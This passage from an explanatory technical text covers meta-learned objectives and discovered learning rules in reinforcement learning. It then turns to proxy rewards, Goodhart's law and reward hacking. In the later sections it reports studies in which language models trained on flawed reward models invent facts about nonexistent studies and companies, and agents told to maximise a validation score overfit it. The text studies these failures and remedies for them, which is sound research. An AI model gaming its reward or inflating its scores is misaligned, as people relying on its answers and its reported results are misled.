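Let φ stand for the settings of the inner objective. One training step gives

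θ′ = θ − α · ∇L_in(θ, φ)

The outer loss at the new parameters is L_out(θ′). It depends on φ only through θ′, so by the chain rule

dL_out/dφ = (∂θ′/∂φ)ᵀ · ∇L_out(θ′)

The factor ∂θ′/∂φ measures how the setting changes the training step, and ∇L_out measures whether that change helps. In the simplest case, φ is the weight of an auxiliary loss, so that L_in = L_main + φ · L_aux. Then ∂θ′/∂φ = −α · g_a, where g_a is the auxiliary gradient, and

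dL_out/dφ = −α · g_a · ∇L_out(θ′)

The method therefore raises the weight when the auxiliary gradient aligns with the outer gradient. This rule resembles the gradient-similarity rule for auxiliary tasks, except that the outer gradient can come from held-out data.

That difference is important, as the earlier problem of estimating one number shows. The inner loss is (x − t)² + φt², with a measurement x = 3, a current estimate t = 2, a step size of 0.1 and no penalty yet (φ = 0). One step moves the estimate to 2.2. Suppose a second, held-out measurement is 1. Then

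∂t′/∂φ = −2αt = −0.4

dL_out/dφ = −0.4 × 2 × (2.2 − 1) = −0.96

The negative sign means a stronger penalty would lower the held-out loss. With φ = 0.5, for example, the estimate would stay at 2 and the held-out loss would be 1.00 instead of 1.44. If the outer loss used the first measurement again, the meta-gradient would be +0.64, and the method would reduce the penalty. An outer loop that reuses the inner loop's data can therefore remove the regularisation it is supposed to tune.

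*Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Cho, Choi and Hong, 2026) applies this one-step formula with separate batches of data for the inner and outer losses. It starts from TD3+BC, the offline method that keeps an agent close to recorded behaviour, and adjusts the strength of that restriction during training. The average score over 15 tasks rose from 61.2 to 83.0. Part of this gain may come from also training separate policies for choosing actions and for learning values.

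Their agent cannot try out its policy during training, so the researchers also need a surrogate for the outer loss. When they scored each step by the change in the agent's own value estimates, the average was 78.8. The average reached 83.0 only when they used a more cautious score, which penalised steps that led to actions where the slope of those estimates was very different.

### Learned rewards

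Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, used a meta-gradient to learn a reward while the agent itself was learning. A neural network with parameters φ gives every action a reward, which the agent adds to the task reward with weight λ. Let G_φ(t) be the return from the learned rewards alone, and J the expected task reward. After one update of the policy,

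dJ/dφ = αλ · Σ over t of (∂G_φ(t)/∂φ) · [∇log π(a_t) · ∇J(θ′)]

The term in square brackets is positive if making action a_t more likely would raise the task reward. The update therefore increases the learned rewards that follow such actions and decreases those that follow actions for which the term is negative.

The researchers added this method to A2C, a close relative of the A3C algorithm behind UNREAL, and trained it on 15 Atari games for 50 million steps each. It beat plain A2C on all 15, with a median gain of 14% in human-normalised score, and did at least as well as a count-based exploration bonus on every game. The comparison with A2C favours the new method, however, because the researchers reported the best of several settings for each game but ran plain A2C with its defaults.

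In tests on five simulated robots, with the same settings for all five, the agent received the task reward only once every 20 steps. Adding the learned reward improved results on four robots and worsened them on the fifth, a four-legged "ant". In another test, the policy trained on the learned reward alone, without receiving the task reward directly. Compared with training on both rewards, it did about as well on three robots, better on one and worse on one. The learned reward therefore contained much of the information the agent needed about the task.

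A reward learned this way has no general guarantee about the policy it leads to, unlike the potential-based bonuses in the section on uncertainty. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a method that learns the weights of a shaping reward in a similar nested search, and notes that no theorem shows the method preserves the best policy.

### Short-sighted and biased meta-gradients

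A one-step meta-gradient measures a reward only by its effect on the next policy, so it can have the wrong sign for anything whose benefit comes later. In the ten-step slot-machine example, an outer loop that covered only one step would include the immediate loss from trying the new machine but not the later gain, and would remove the bonus. It would also tend to turn off weight decay, since language models with weight decay start with a higher loss and end with a lower one.

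Looking further ahead means differentiating through more updates, and the computer has to store or recompute the parameters after each one. An agent's life can contain thousands of updates. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019) differentiate through a limited number of them and train another network to estimate how much task reward the agent will earn in the rest of its life. This estimate was crucial in their experiments, although any error in it distorts the meta-gradient.

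Their reward network takes the agent's entire history as input, including earlier episodes, so it can reward an agent for visiting a new place and stop once the agent has been there. Each new agent starts with random parameters and inherits only the reward. In small test worlds, the learned rewards encouraged agents to explore uncertain states and prepare for changes in the task. They also helped new kinds of agent and still worked when the effects of actions changed, whereas copied policies did not transfer well. The researchers attribute this to the reward capturing what an agent should strive for, while a policy captures how it should behave. However, an agent needs time to learn from a reward, while a copied policy works immediately.

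Meta-gradients can be biased even over a single step. The formula multiplies two quantities that the agent has to estimate from experience. If the estimates come from separate episodes, their errors are unrelated and average out. The 2018 method saves data by using the same episode for both. It corrects for the old policy having produced that episode, but a lucky episode still affects both estimates, so their errors are related and need not average out.

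Evolution avoids these problems because it uses only the final score. In 2018, Houthooft and colleagues applied it to loss functions in their method, evolved policy gradients. The outer loop makes many random changes to the parameters of a loss network, trains an agent with each version, and moves the parameters towards the versions that gave the highest returns. Each agent can train to the end, so a benefit that arrives late still counts. But each update needs many training runs, and a single score gives little information about which of the many parameters should change.

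### From learned losses to learned learning rules

In 2018, Xu, van Hasselt and Silver used meta-gradients to adjust an agent's discount factor during training. In 2020, Xu and others gave the outer loop more control by replacing the formula for the agent's learning targets with a neural network, which they trained while the agent played. The agent needed time to find a good objective, but its median score on Atari games eventually passed that of a strong conventional algorithm.

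These agents still relied on ideas that people had chosen, such as estimating future reward. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) used the outer loop to find both what an agent should predict and how it should learn from those predictions. They trained this learning rule on simple tasks such as grid worlds, and it also worked on Atari games.

Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, the project page for a paper in *Nature*, describe a much larger version. Each agent has a network that outputs its policy, an estimate of the value of each action, and a list of extra numbers with no assigned meaning. A second network, the meta-network, takes the agent's outputs and rewards as input and produces targets for the policy and the extra numbers, which the agent's training step moves towards those targets. At first the meta-network is random, so the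 agents learn nothing useful. Many agents share it, each in its own environment, and the meta-gradient updates it to improve their later performance.

During discovery, some of the extra numbers came to predict large rewards and how random the policy would soon be. The team discovered one rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and tested it on two other groups of games, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They then added those groups to the training set to discover a second rule, Disco103. They also used both rules to train new agents in Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, which were not in either rule's training set. They report that the rules matched or beat the best existing methods on several benchmarks, and that results improved with a larger and more varied set of training environments.

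### Independent tests of the discovered rule

The release of Disco103 allowed others to test it under different conditions. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, used it to train small agents on six tasks for 4 million steps. For the four Atari games among them, the agents read the console's 128 bytes of memory instead of the screen. GREMLIN itself is a successor that uses the same discovery procedure but replaces human-made games with random ones. The table gives average scores over five agents, where higher is better:

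| Task | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

Disco103 trained useful agents on most of these tasks but scored below DQN, an algorithm from 2015, on four of the six. On Breakout it did hardly better than the untrained rule. These agents were far smaller than those for which the rule was discovered, and they were trained for much less time, so the results do not contradict the original claims, but they suggest that the rule's advantage depends on the kind of agent and the amount of training.

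GREMLIN's random games test how much of a learning rule can come from experience that no human designed. In each game, a random neural network determines how the state changes. Half of the reward depends on matching the choices of another random network, and half on the resulting state. Gaspard trained the rule on 16 such games. The trained rule then produced better agents than the untrained rule on all 16, on four unseen random games and on the six human-made tasks. It closed 96% of the gap between random play and DQN on the unseen random games, but stayed below DQN on all six tasks in the table. There was only one discovery run, and the agents' scores varied widely. On Space Invaders, three agents scored at least 271 and the other two scored 19 and 34.

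Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, tested Disco103, a rule that came from single-agent environments, on tasks in which two agents must cooperate. In short navigation runs, the team's return rose by 1.07. But when they paired the trained agent with its partner's original, untrained policy, the return was 0.12 lower than before training, so the partner's learning had hidden a decline in the agent's own skill. With eight times as much training, Disco103 narrowly overtook MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO.

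The advantage was clearer with new partners. In Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, MAPPO agents scored 18.5 with the partner they had trained with but 3.0 with new ones. Disco103 agents scored 10.0 with new partners.

### Language models that write learning algorithms

A meta-network can contain thousands of numbers that are hard to interpret. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022) addresses this by learning part of an objective as a neural network, then studying that network and writing a short formula that behaves similarly. Language models can instead search over readable code from the start.

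*RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to rewrite five parts of a working algorithm, including its losses, learning targets and exploration bonuses. The model first changes one part at a time, then several together. Every candidate trains for 50,000 steps. The most promising go on to a 200,000-step test, and five finalists go on to a million-step test with three random seeds.

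The search improved on its starting program in all 26 combinations of task and algorithm. For SAC, a common algorithm for controlling robots, the median gain was 40%. But the team's own version of SAC was a weak starting point. When they started from well-known public versions on nine of the tasks, the median gain fell to 2.6%. On four of those nine tasks, the program evolved from the weak version scored below the unevolved public version. On a running robot task, for example, evolution raised the weak version's score from 5,094 to 9,054, while the public version scored 11,002.

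The code shows that in 16 of 17 cases, the best SAC program replaced the squared error in its value estimates with a loss that grows more slowly for large errors. This reduces the influence of the occasional very large errors in value estimates, just as using the median instead of the mean reduces the influence of extreme values in heavy-tailed data. The agreement between searches is weaker evidence than it looks, because such losses are well known and a language model is likely to generate them.

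Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, tried to force more original results by forbidding standard components such as temporal-difference learning. Their two best algorithms learn a model of the environment and plan a few steps ahead. The team selected them on five tasks and tested them on five more. On the new tasks, both clearly beat the standard algorithms at swimming and tied with them at balancing a pendulum, but neither matched SAC on the other three. On a walking robot, SAC scored 4,595 and the better of the two scored 1,604. These are the scores after separate tuning for each task.

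### What the search costs

The searches used different hardware and produced different things, so their costs are only roughly comparable:

| Search | Reported computation |
|---|---|
| Disco103 | 2,048 TPU cores for 60 hours, or about 123,000 core-hours |
| GREMLIN | 616 GPU-hours |
| RLDiscover, each search | About 87 GPU-hours to evaluate 230 programs |
| Sygkounas and colleagues, each search | About 1,200 GPU-hours for ten generations |

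The compute used to find Disco103 can be spread over every agent that later uses the rule, whereas the compute for a single-task search has to be justified by the gains on that task. RLDiscover's 87 GPU-hours would be enough for roughly 9 to 22 full evaluations of an ordinary algorithm, each with three training runs, which an engineer could use to tune the algorithm. The reported gains compare the evolved programs with starting programs that did not receive this extra tuning.

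RLDiscover saves compute by screening candidates early with a 50,000-step test, since fully training all 230 would take about 1,330 GPU-hours. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this test can reject algorithms that start slowly but finish well. The search can therefore favour short-term progress, as a truncated meta-gradient can, even though it uses no gradients.

It is also unclear which kind of search works best for a given amount of computation. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a severe lack of comparisons between approaches.

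### Overfitting to the training tasks

A search can overfit through chance alone. Suppose 100 candidates are equally good, and random variation between training runs gives each score a standard error of 5 points. The best score will be about 12.5 points too high on average. A designer can detect this by testing the winner again with new random seeds.

One of RLDiscover's largest gains was on a task in which a robot arm picks up an object and moves it, where the average return rose from 6.8 to 964.7. The three runs behind the new average scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9, so the evolved program failed in two of them. The final selection also used the reported scores, which favours programs that scored well by chance.

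Testing a rule with new random seeds cannot reveal whether it relies on special features of its training tasks. Li and colleagues tested four evolved programs, each on eight locomotion tasks it had not been trained on. Three programs improved on the original algorithm in six or seven of the eight tasks. The fourth, which had evolved on a walking robot, did so in only two. It changed its behaviour after fixed numbers of steps, which suited its own training task, while one of the more successful programs timed its changes by the fraction of training completed.

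Testing on unseen tasks is therefore as important for a learning rule as testing on unseen examples is for a model. *DiscoGen* (2026) generates search problems in which some tasks are kept hidden until the final test. In one problem, the search develops an algorithm on the Atari games Breakout and Freeway, and the algorithm is then tested on other tasks. A separate system wrote instructions for the search using earlier results, including scores on the hidden tasks. It concluded that balanced improvements across both games carried over best, and that gains on one game at the expense of the other indicated poor generalisation.

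## When does a different objective make the result worse?

In the Mountain Car experiment, a reward for distance from the valley floor taught the car to avoid the flag. The designers knew the true objective exactly but chose a different one to help a limited learner. In other cases, nobody can write down the true objective. A company that wants a chatbot to give good medical advice has no formula for good advice, so it trains on something it can compute, such as a second model's prediction of how people would rate each answer. Researchers usually call this substitute a *proxy*.

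If a surrogate does harm, its designer can see this in the true score and drop it. The designer of a proxy can only compare it with a better and more expensive proxy, such as expert judgement. In both cases, training raises the inner objective, whatever the reason for choosing it. When a learner raises the inner objective in ways that lower true performance, researchers call it *reward hacking*. The general pattern is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

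### How a useful objective becomes harmful

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs, whose true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy objective is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature that is strongest in the third output. The proxy scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst output scores highest, just ahead of the best.

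Suppose that an untrained model produces the three outputs with probabilities of 30%, 69% and 1%, and that training with strength β multiplies each probability by exp(β × proxy score) and rescales them to add up to 1. The averages are then:

| Strength β | Proxy score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.524 | 0.69 |
| 40 | 0.620 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.624 | 0.80 |
| 200 | 0.633 | 0.58 |
| 300 | 0.639 | 0.43 |

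At first, training mainly replaces the second output with the first, which improves both scores. Once the second output has almost disappeared, the proxy can rise further only if the third output replaces the first. True quality then halves while the proxy gains just 0.02. The same would happen if the designer had known the true quality and added the irrelevant feature to speed up learning.

Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, measured this kind of failure by training an agent to balance a pole on a cart. The agent scored 499 with a helper reward for copying a good strategy, and 9 with a helper reward for copying a bad one. They also describe a grid world with a reward of 100 at the goal and a helper reward of 50 in the centre, where an agent can learn to circle the centre and never reach the goal.

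An inaccurate objective does not always make the result worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant still ranks every output correctly. It also cites work in which true reward improves steadily, declines immediately, or declines and then recovers, depending on the conditions.

### Unhackable objectives

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, studied when a designer can rule out harm in advance. Let J₁ and J₂ be the expected returns under two reward functions. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

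J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Otherwise it is *unhackable*, and a change that raises the proxy return can never lower the true one.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that gives a reward of 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot always cleans the same rooms.

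That second proxy also becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Suppose the robot always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten. On average, it earns 0.9 from the proxy, and its work is worth 1.9 to the owner. If it instead cleans only the attic, its proxy reward rises to 1, but the value of its work to the owner falls to 1.

Skalse and colleagues consider all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random. They prove that, for any two reward functions, some change of policy raises the expected return on one and lowers it on the other, unless one function gives every policy the same return or both rank all policies identically. The paper's abstract includes only the first exception.

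The proof is short if policies can remember the past. Suppose that a pair of rewards is unhackable and neither reward is constant. Take a policy that is best under both rewards and one that is worst under both. At the start, the agent picks the best policy with probability p and the worst policy otherwise. For any other policy π, this mixture has the same return as π under the first reward at some p = α, and under the second at some p = β. If α and β differed, a value of p between them would give the mixture a higher return than π under one reward and a lower return under the other, so the pair would be hackable. So α = β for every policy, which means that the rewards rank all policies identically.

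The result still holds if the designer considers only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy. But for any finite list of policies that behave differently, some non-constant proxy is unhackable and ranks the policies differently from the true reward.

For surrogates, the theorem means that no inner objective with a different ranking is safe for every learner. Potential-based bonuses avoid the problem because they leave the ranking unchanged. An objective that changes the ranking doesn't necessarily give a worse result, though. A single misranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, but training may never reach those two policies. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The worm-eating bird's mixed reward, which mostly rewarded novelty, must have misranked some policies, yet the bird caught far more worms with it.

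If the designer later improves the learner, it may reach policies that it could not find before, and the surrogate objective may rank some of them incorrectly. The designer then has to test the surrogate again.

### Why true reward rises and then falls

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the rise and fall geometrically. They describe a policy by its *occupancy measure* η, which lists how often the agent takes each action a in each state s, with later steps discounted. The expected return is then a weighted sum:

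J = Σ η(s, a) · R(s, a)

Each reward function R is therefore a direction in the space of such lists, and the return rises steadily in that direction. The lists that some policy can achieve fill a shape with flat faces.

Training on a proxy reward at first moves the policy in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true return if the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90°. When the policy reaches a face of the feasible set, it has to move along that face in a direction that still raises the proxy. That direction may be more than 90° from the true reward, in which case the true return falls. Each new face turns the path further from the proxy's direction, so a fall becomes more likely as training continues.

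Suppose a robot works eight hours a day. Job A takes two hours and job B takes one. The proxy counts all jobs, but the true score counts only A jobs. The directions that increase the two scores fastest are 45° apart. Starting from one job of each kind, training adds both kinds equally until the day is full, at an average of 2.67 of each per day. After that, the robot can raise the proxy only by replacing each A with two Bs, and it ends with eight Bs. The proxy rises from 2 to 8 overall, while the true score rises from 1 to 2.67 and then falls to 0.

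Karwowski and colleagues tested training on proxy rewards in small simulated worlds, including grids, trees and worlds with random transitions. They drew a true reward and an unrelated one at random, then blended them to make proxies of varying accuracy. As they trained more strongly on each proxy, the true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. This rate depends on how they generated the worlds and proxies, so it is not an estimate for practical systems. The falls were milder for agents with a lower discount factor, which is another reason to plan with a short horizon when the reward is flawed.

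They also derive a stopping rule. The designer supplies θ, an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, and stops training before the first step for which

gain in proxy return / distance moved in η < sin θ · ‖R₁‖

Here ‖R₁‖ is the length of the proxy's reward vector, excluding any part that no policy can affect. As long as the ratio stays above this limit, the return cannot decrease for any reward within an angle θ of the proxy. In the example with θ = 45°, the limit is 1. The proxy rises by 1.41 per unit of distance until the day is full and by 0.45 after that, so the rule stops training exactly at the peak.

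The rule can also stop training unnecessarily. If only B jobs had value, the true reward would again be 45° from the proxy, but stopping would leave the robot with 2.67 B jobs instead of eight. In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in the true return but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of world. If the designer sets θ too low, the true return can still fall as far as it would without the rule.

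### Very capable agents

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) analyses an agent that optimises a proxy almost perfectly. In the paper's model, the designer fixes the proxy in advance, and the proxy scores only outcomes, not the actions that produced them. The agent knows its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The model also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that one outcome is good doesn't help predict whether another is. Which outcomes the agent can bring about is also unrelated to how good they are.

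They define catastrophe using two baselines. The first is an agent that acts without any knowledge, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies still, which is useless but harmless. The second is a highly capable agent that pursues an arbitrary goal and may rearrange the world into something nobody values. Performance is catastrophic if its value is below a threshold V† between the two. Their main theorem states that, to avoid catastrophe, the proxy must contain at least

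(1/p) · [ V† · log₂(V†/v) + (1 − V†) · log₂((1 − V†)/(1 − v)) ]

bits of information about the true reward. Here v is the value of the second baseline plus half its standard deviation, and p is the average chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, for whichever outcome makes this chance highest.

With V† = 0.5 and v = 0.001, the expression in brackets is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs about four million bits, which would take at least four million yes-or-no judgements. If p is one in a trillion, it needs about four trillion bits. The factor 1/p is there because the designer does not know which outcomes will be achievable, so they must identify enough good ones to be sure that some are.

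The result is alarming only if p is extremely small and preferences have little structure. Marklund and colleagues argue that p is tiny for an agent that manages complex software. The independence assumption is harder to accept, because people who object to one power cut will object to most others. A second theorem assumes that the agent generalises perfectly within known groups of outcomes, but still assumes that the groups are independent.

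Another of their theorems shows that limiting optimisation can make a poor proxy useful. Under a mild condition, for any amount of information, however small, some proxy optimised at some strength does better than the harmless baseline. The theorem does not give a way to find that strength. The analysis also assumes a fixed proxy, whereas the designer of a surrogate can measure the true score and revise the surrogate. Marklund and colleagues suggest a similar approach for proxies, in which the agent keeps learning people's preferences while it operates.

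### Reward models in language-model training

Many developers train a *reward model* to predict which answers people prefer, then train a language model to score well on it. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) summarises a study by Gao and colleagues in which the reward model's score kept rising during this training, while the score from a stronger "gold" model peaked and then fell. Training moves the language model towards answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, so the reward model has to extrapolate. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the same pattern occurs in methods without a separate reward model, and even when a program only selects the highest-scoring of several answers.

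In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that a different objective can make the result worse when a cheap language model grades answers against lists of criteria. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with such a judge, and every 20 steps a stronger model graded its answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score on the same answers climbed to 72%. If the training judge were only too generous by a fixed amount, the two scores would not have moved in opposite directions, although the stronger judge can also make mistakes.

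As a remedy, they ignored a random part of each list at every training step, so that the model could not rely on satisfying the same criteria every time. The table gives the stronger judge's scores in per cent:

| Training | Peak | Average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, all criteria | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine, about half dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science, all criteria | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science, about half dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 |

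Dropping criteria slowed the decline but did not prevent it.

Training on a proxy reward can also start to reduce accuracy early on. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of a legal-reasoning model, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 between training steps 15 and 45, while accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% to 33%.

In other cases true quality levels off instead of falling. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1 to 2 billion parameters for 600 steps, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in the gold score, but the gold score hardly fell from its peak. They attribute the small decline to the penalty, and the decline was larger in a single run with a weaker penalty.

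However, an average score that is no worse can still hide bad behaviour. Neither proxy could check facts, and one gave higher scores to confident detail. Models trained on that proxy invented details about nonexistent studies, towns and companies in at least 97% of tests. Models trained on the other left most factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead.

More data made the reward models harder to exploit. When a program picked the best of 64 answers, 42% of the proxy gain had no matching gold gain for reward models trained on 5,000 comparisons, compared with 17% for those trained on 80,000.

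### Overfitting the validation score

A validation score is only an estimate of performance on the true objective. A search over many training objectives can therefore select one that scores better than the standard objective because of errors in that estimate, even when every candidate is actually worse.

Suppose a standard loss gives a classifier with 90% true accuracy, and a search tries 100 alternative losses that each give 89%. On a validation set of 400 examples, each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best alternative will score about 93% on average. The search will therefore almost always replace the standard loss with a worse one, with an apparent gain of about three points. With 10,000 validation examples, the standard error is 0.3 points, and this happens only about a quarter of the time. In practice, models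 tested on the same examples tend to make related errors, which reduces the effect.

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, measured how often this happens when people tune training settings. They define *overtuning* as

test error of the current choice − lowest test error of any choice so far

where the choices are the settings that had the best validation score at some point in the search. They reanalysed seven large collections of tuning runs, leaving out runs in which tuning had hardly improved the test score at any point. About 60% of the remaining runs had no overtuning. In about 10%, the final choice was worse on test data than the default or first setting tried. The rates varied widely, and in two of the collections more than half of the runs had some overtuning.

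AI research agents can run such searches at scale. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, gave Claude-based agents eight machine-learning tasks and found little overfitting under ordinary instructions. A fresh agent with no access to the validation set could largely reproduce the results from a 32-token description, so the successful methods depended on few details of that set. The researchers then gave agents direct access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on fresh data.

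Errors in measurement can look like overfitting. Earlier work on agents in data-science competitions, cited in *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), found that choosing the final entry by its test score instead of its validation score would have raised the share of medal-winning runs by 9 to 13 percentage points. Based on its own experiments, *AIRA2* attributes this gap to noisy evaluation, not memorised data. For example, a software bug can inflate an entry's score, or a random split of the data can favour it, so the search may select an entry that is worse than its score suggests.

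### Fading out, stopping early and checking on fresh data

Fading out the surrogate works best when its benefit is temporary, as with an exploration bonus that has already led the agent to a reward. Gupta and colleagues used an outer loop to adjust the weight of the helper reward according to the true task score. This raised the agent's score with the bad helper from 9 to 475. With the good helper it scored 487, slightly less than the 499 from simply adding the helper reward. This method needs a true reward that the agent can train on, so it cannot replace a proxy for human judgement. It is also unsuitable for a penalty that prevents overfitting, because the overfitting can return when the penalty is removed.

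To use early stopping, the designer needs either a limit on the proxy's error or occasional measurements of true quality, but does not need to train on the true objective. In Yang and colleagues' science experiment, stopping at the peak would have given a score of 67.5% without any change to the reward. Dropping half the criteria and continuing to train gave an average of only 57.4%. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much per token as the training judge, so the researchers could afford to use it every 20 steps but not on every training answer. However, choosing the best of 30 such checks is also a search over noisy scores, so the designer needs fresh data to estimate the chosen model's true quality.

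Fresh data can reveal a false gain, but it does not produce a better model. In the example with 100 losses, the winner's accuracy would on average fall back to 89% on another 400 examples. That test could not reliably show that the winner was worse than the standard loss, because the one-point difference is smaller than the standard error. Schneider and colleagues also cite a large study in which holding out an extra set for the final choice made the results worse, while drawing a new random split for each candidate improved them.

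A validation set stays reliable for more tests if each test reveals less about it. Bertran and colleagues told their agents only whether a new model had beaten the best one so far, and the agents did at least as well as with full scores. With 5,000 validation examples and up to 50 tests, this method guarantees with 95% confidence that the measured accuracies of all of the first seven new best models are within 4.7 percentage points of their true values.

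Designers can also update a proxy with new judgements during training, but the model may still learn to exploit it. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) repeatedly updated a reward model that learned only from numerical scores given by another model acting as the expert. The language model was exploiting the reward model again within 200 steps of every update.

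Wang and colleagues instead checked a random share of answers during training. For each checked answer, they replaced the proxy score with the gold score and subtracted a penalty if the proxy score had been much too high. They varied the share of answers checked but kept that share times the penalty constant. Separate judges preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's 66.6% of the time after training without checks, 67.2% when 2% of answers were checked with a large penalty, and 71.4% when 20% were checked with a small one. The rare, large penalties made training less stable because a few answers dominated each update.
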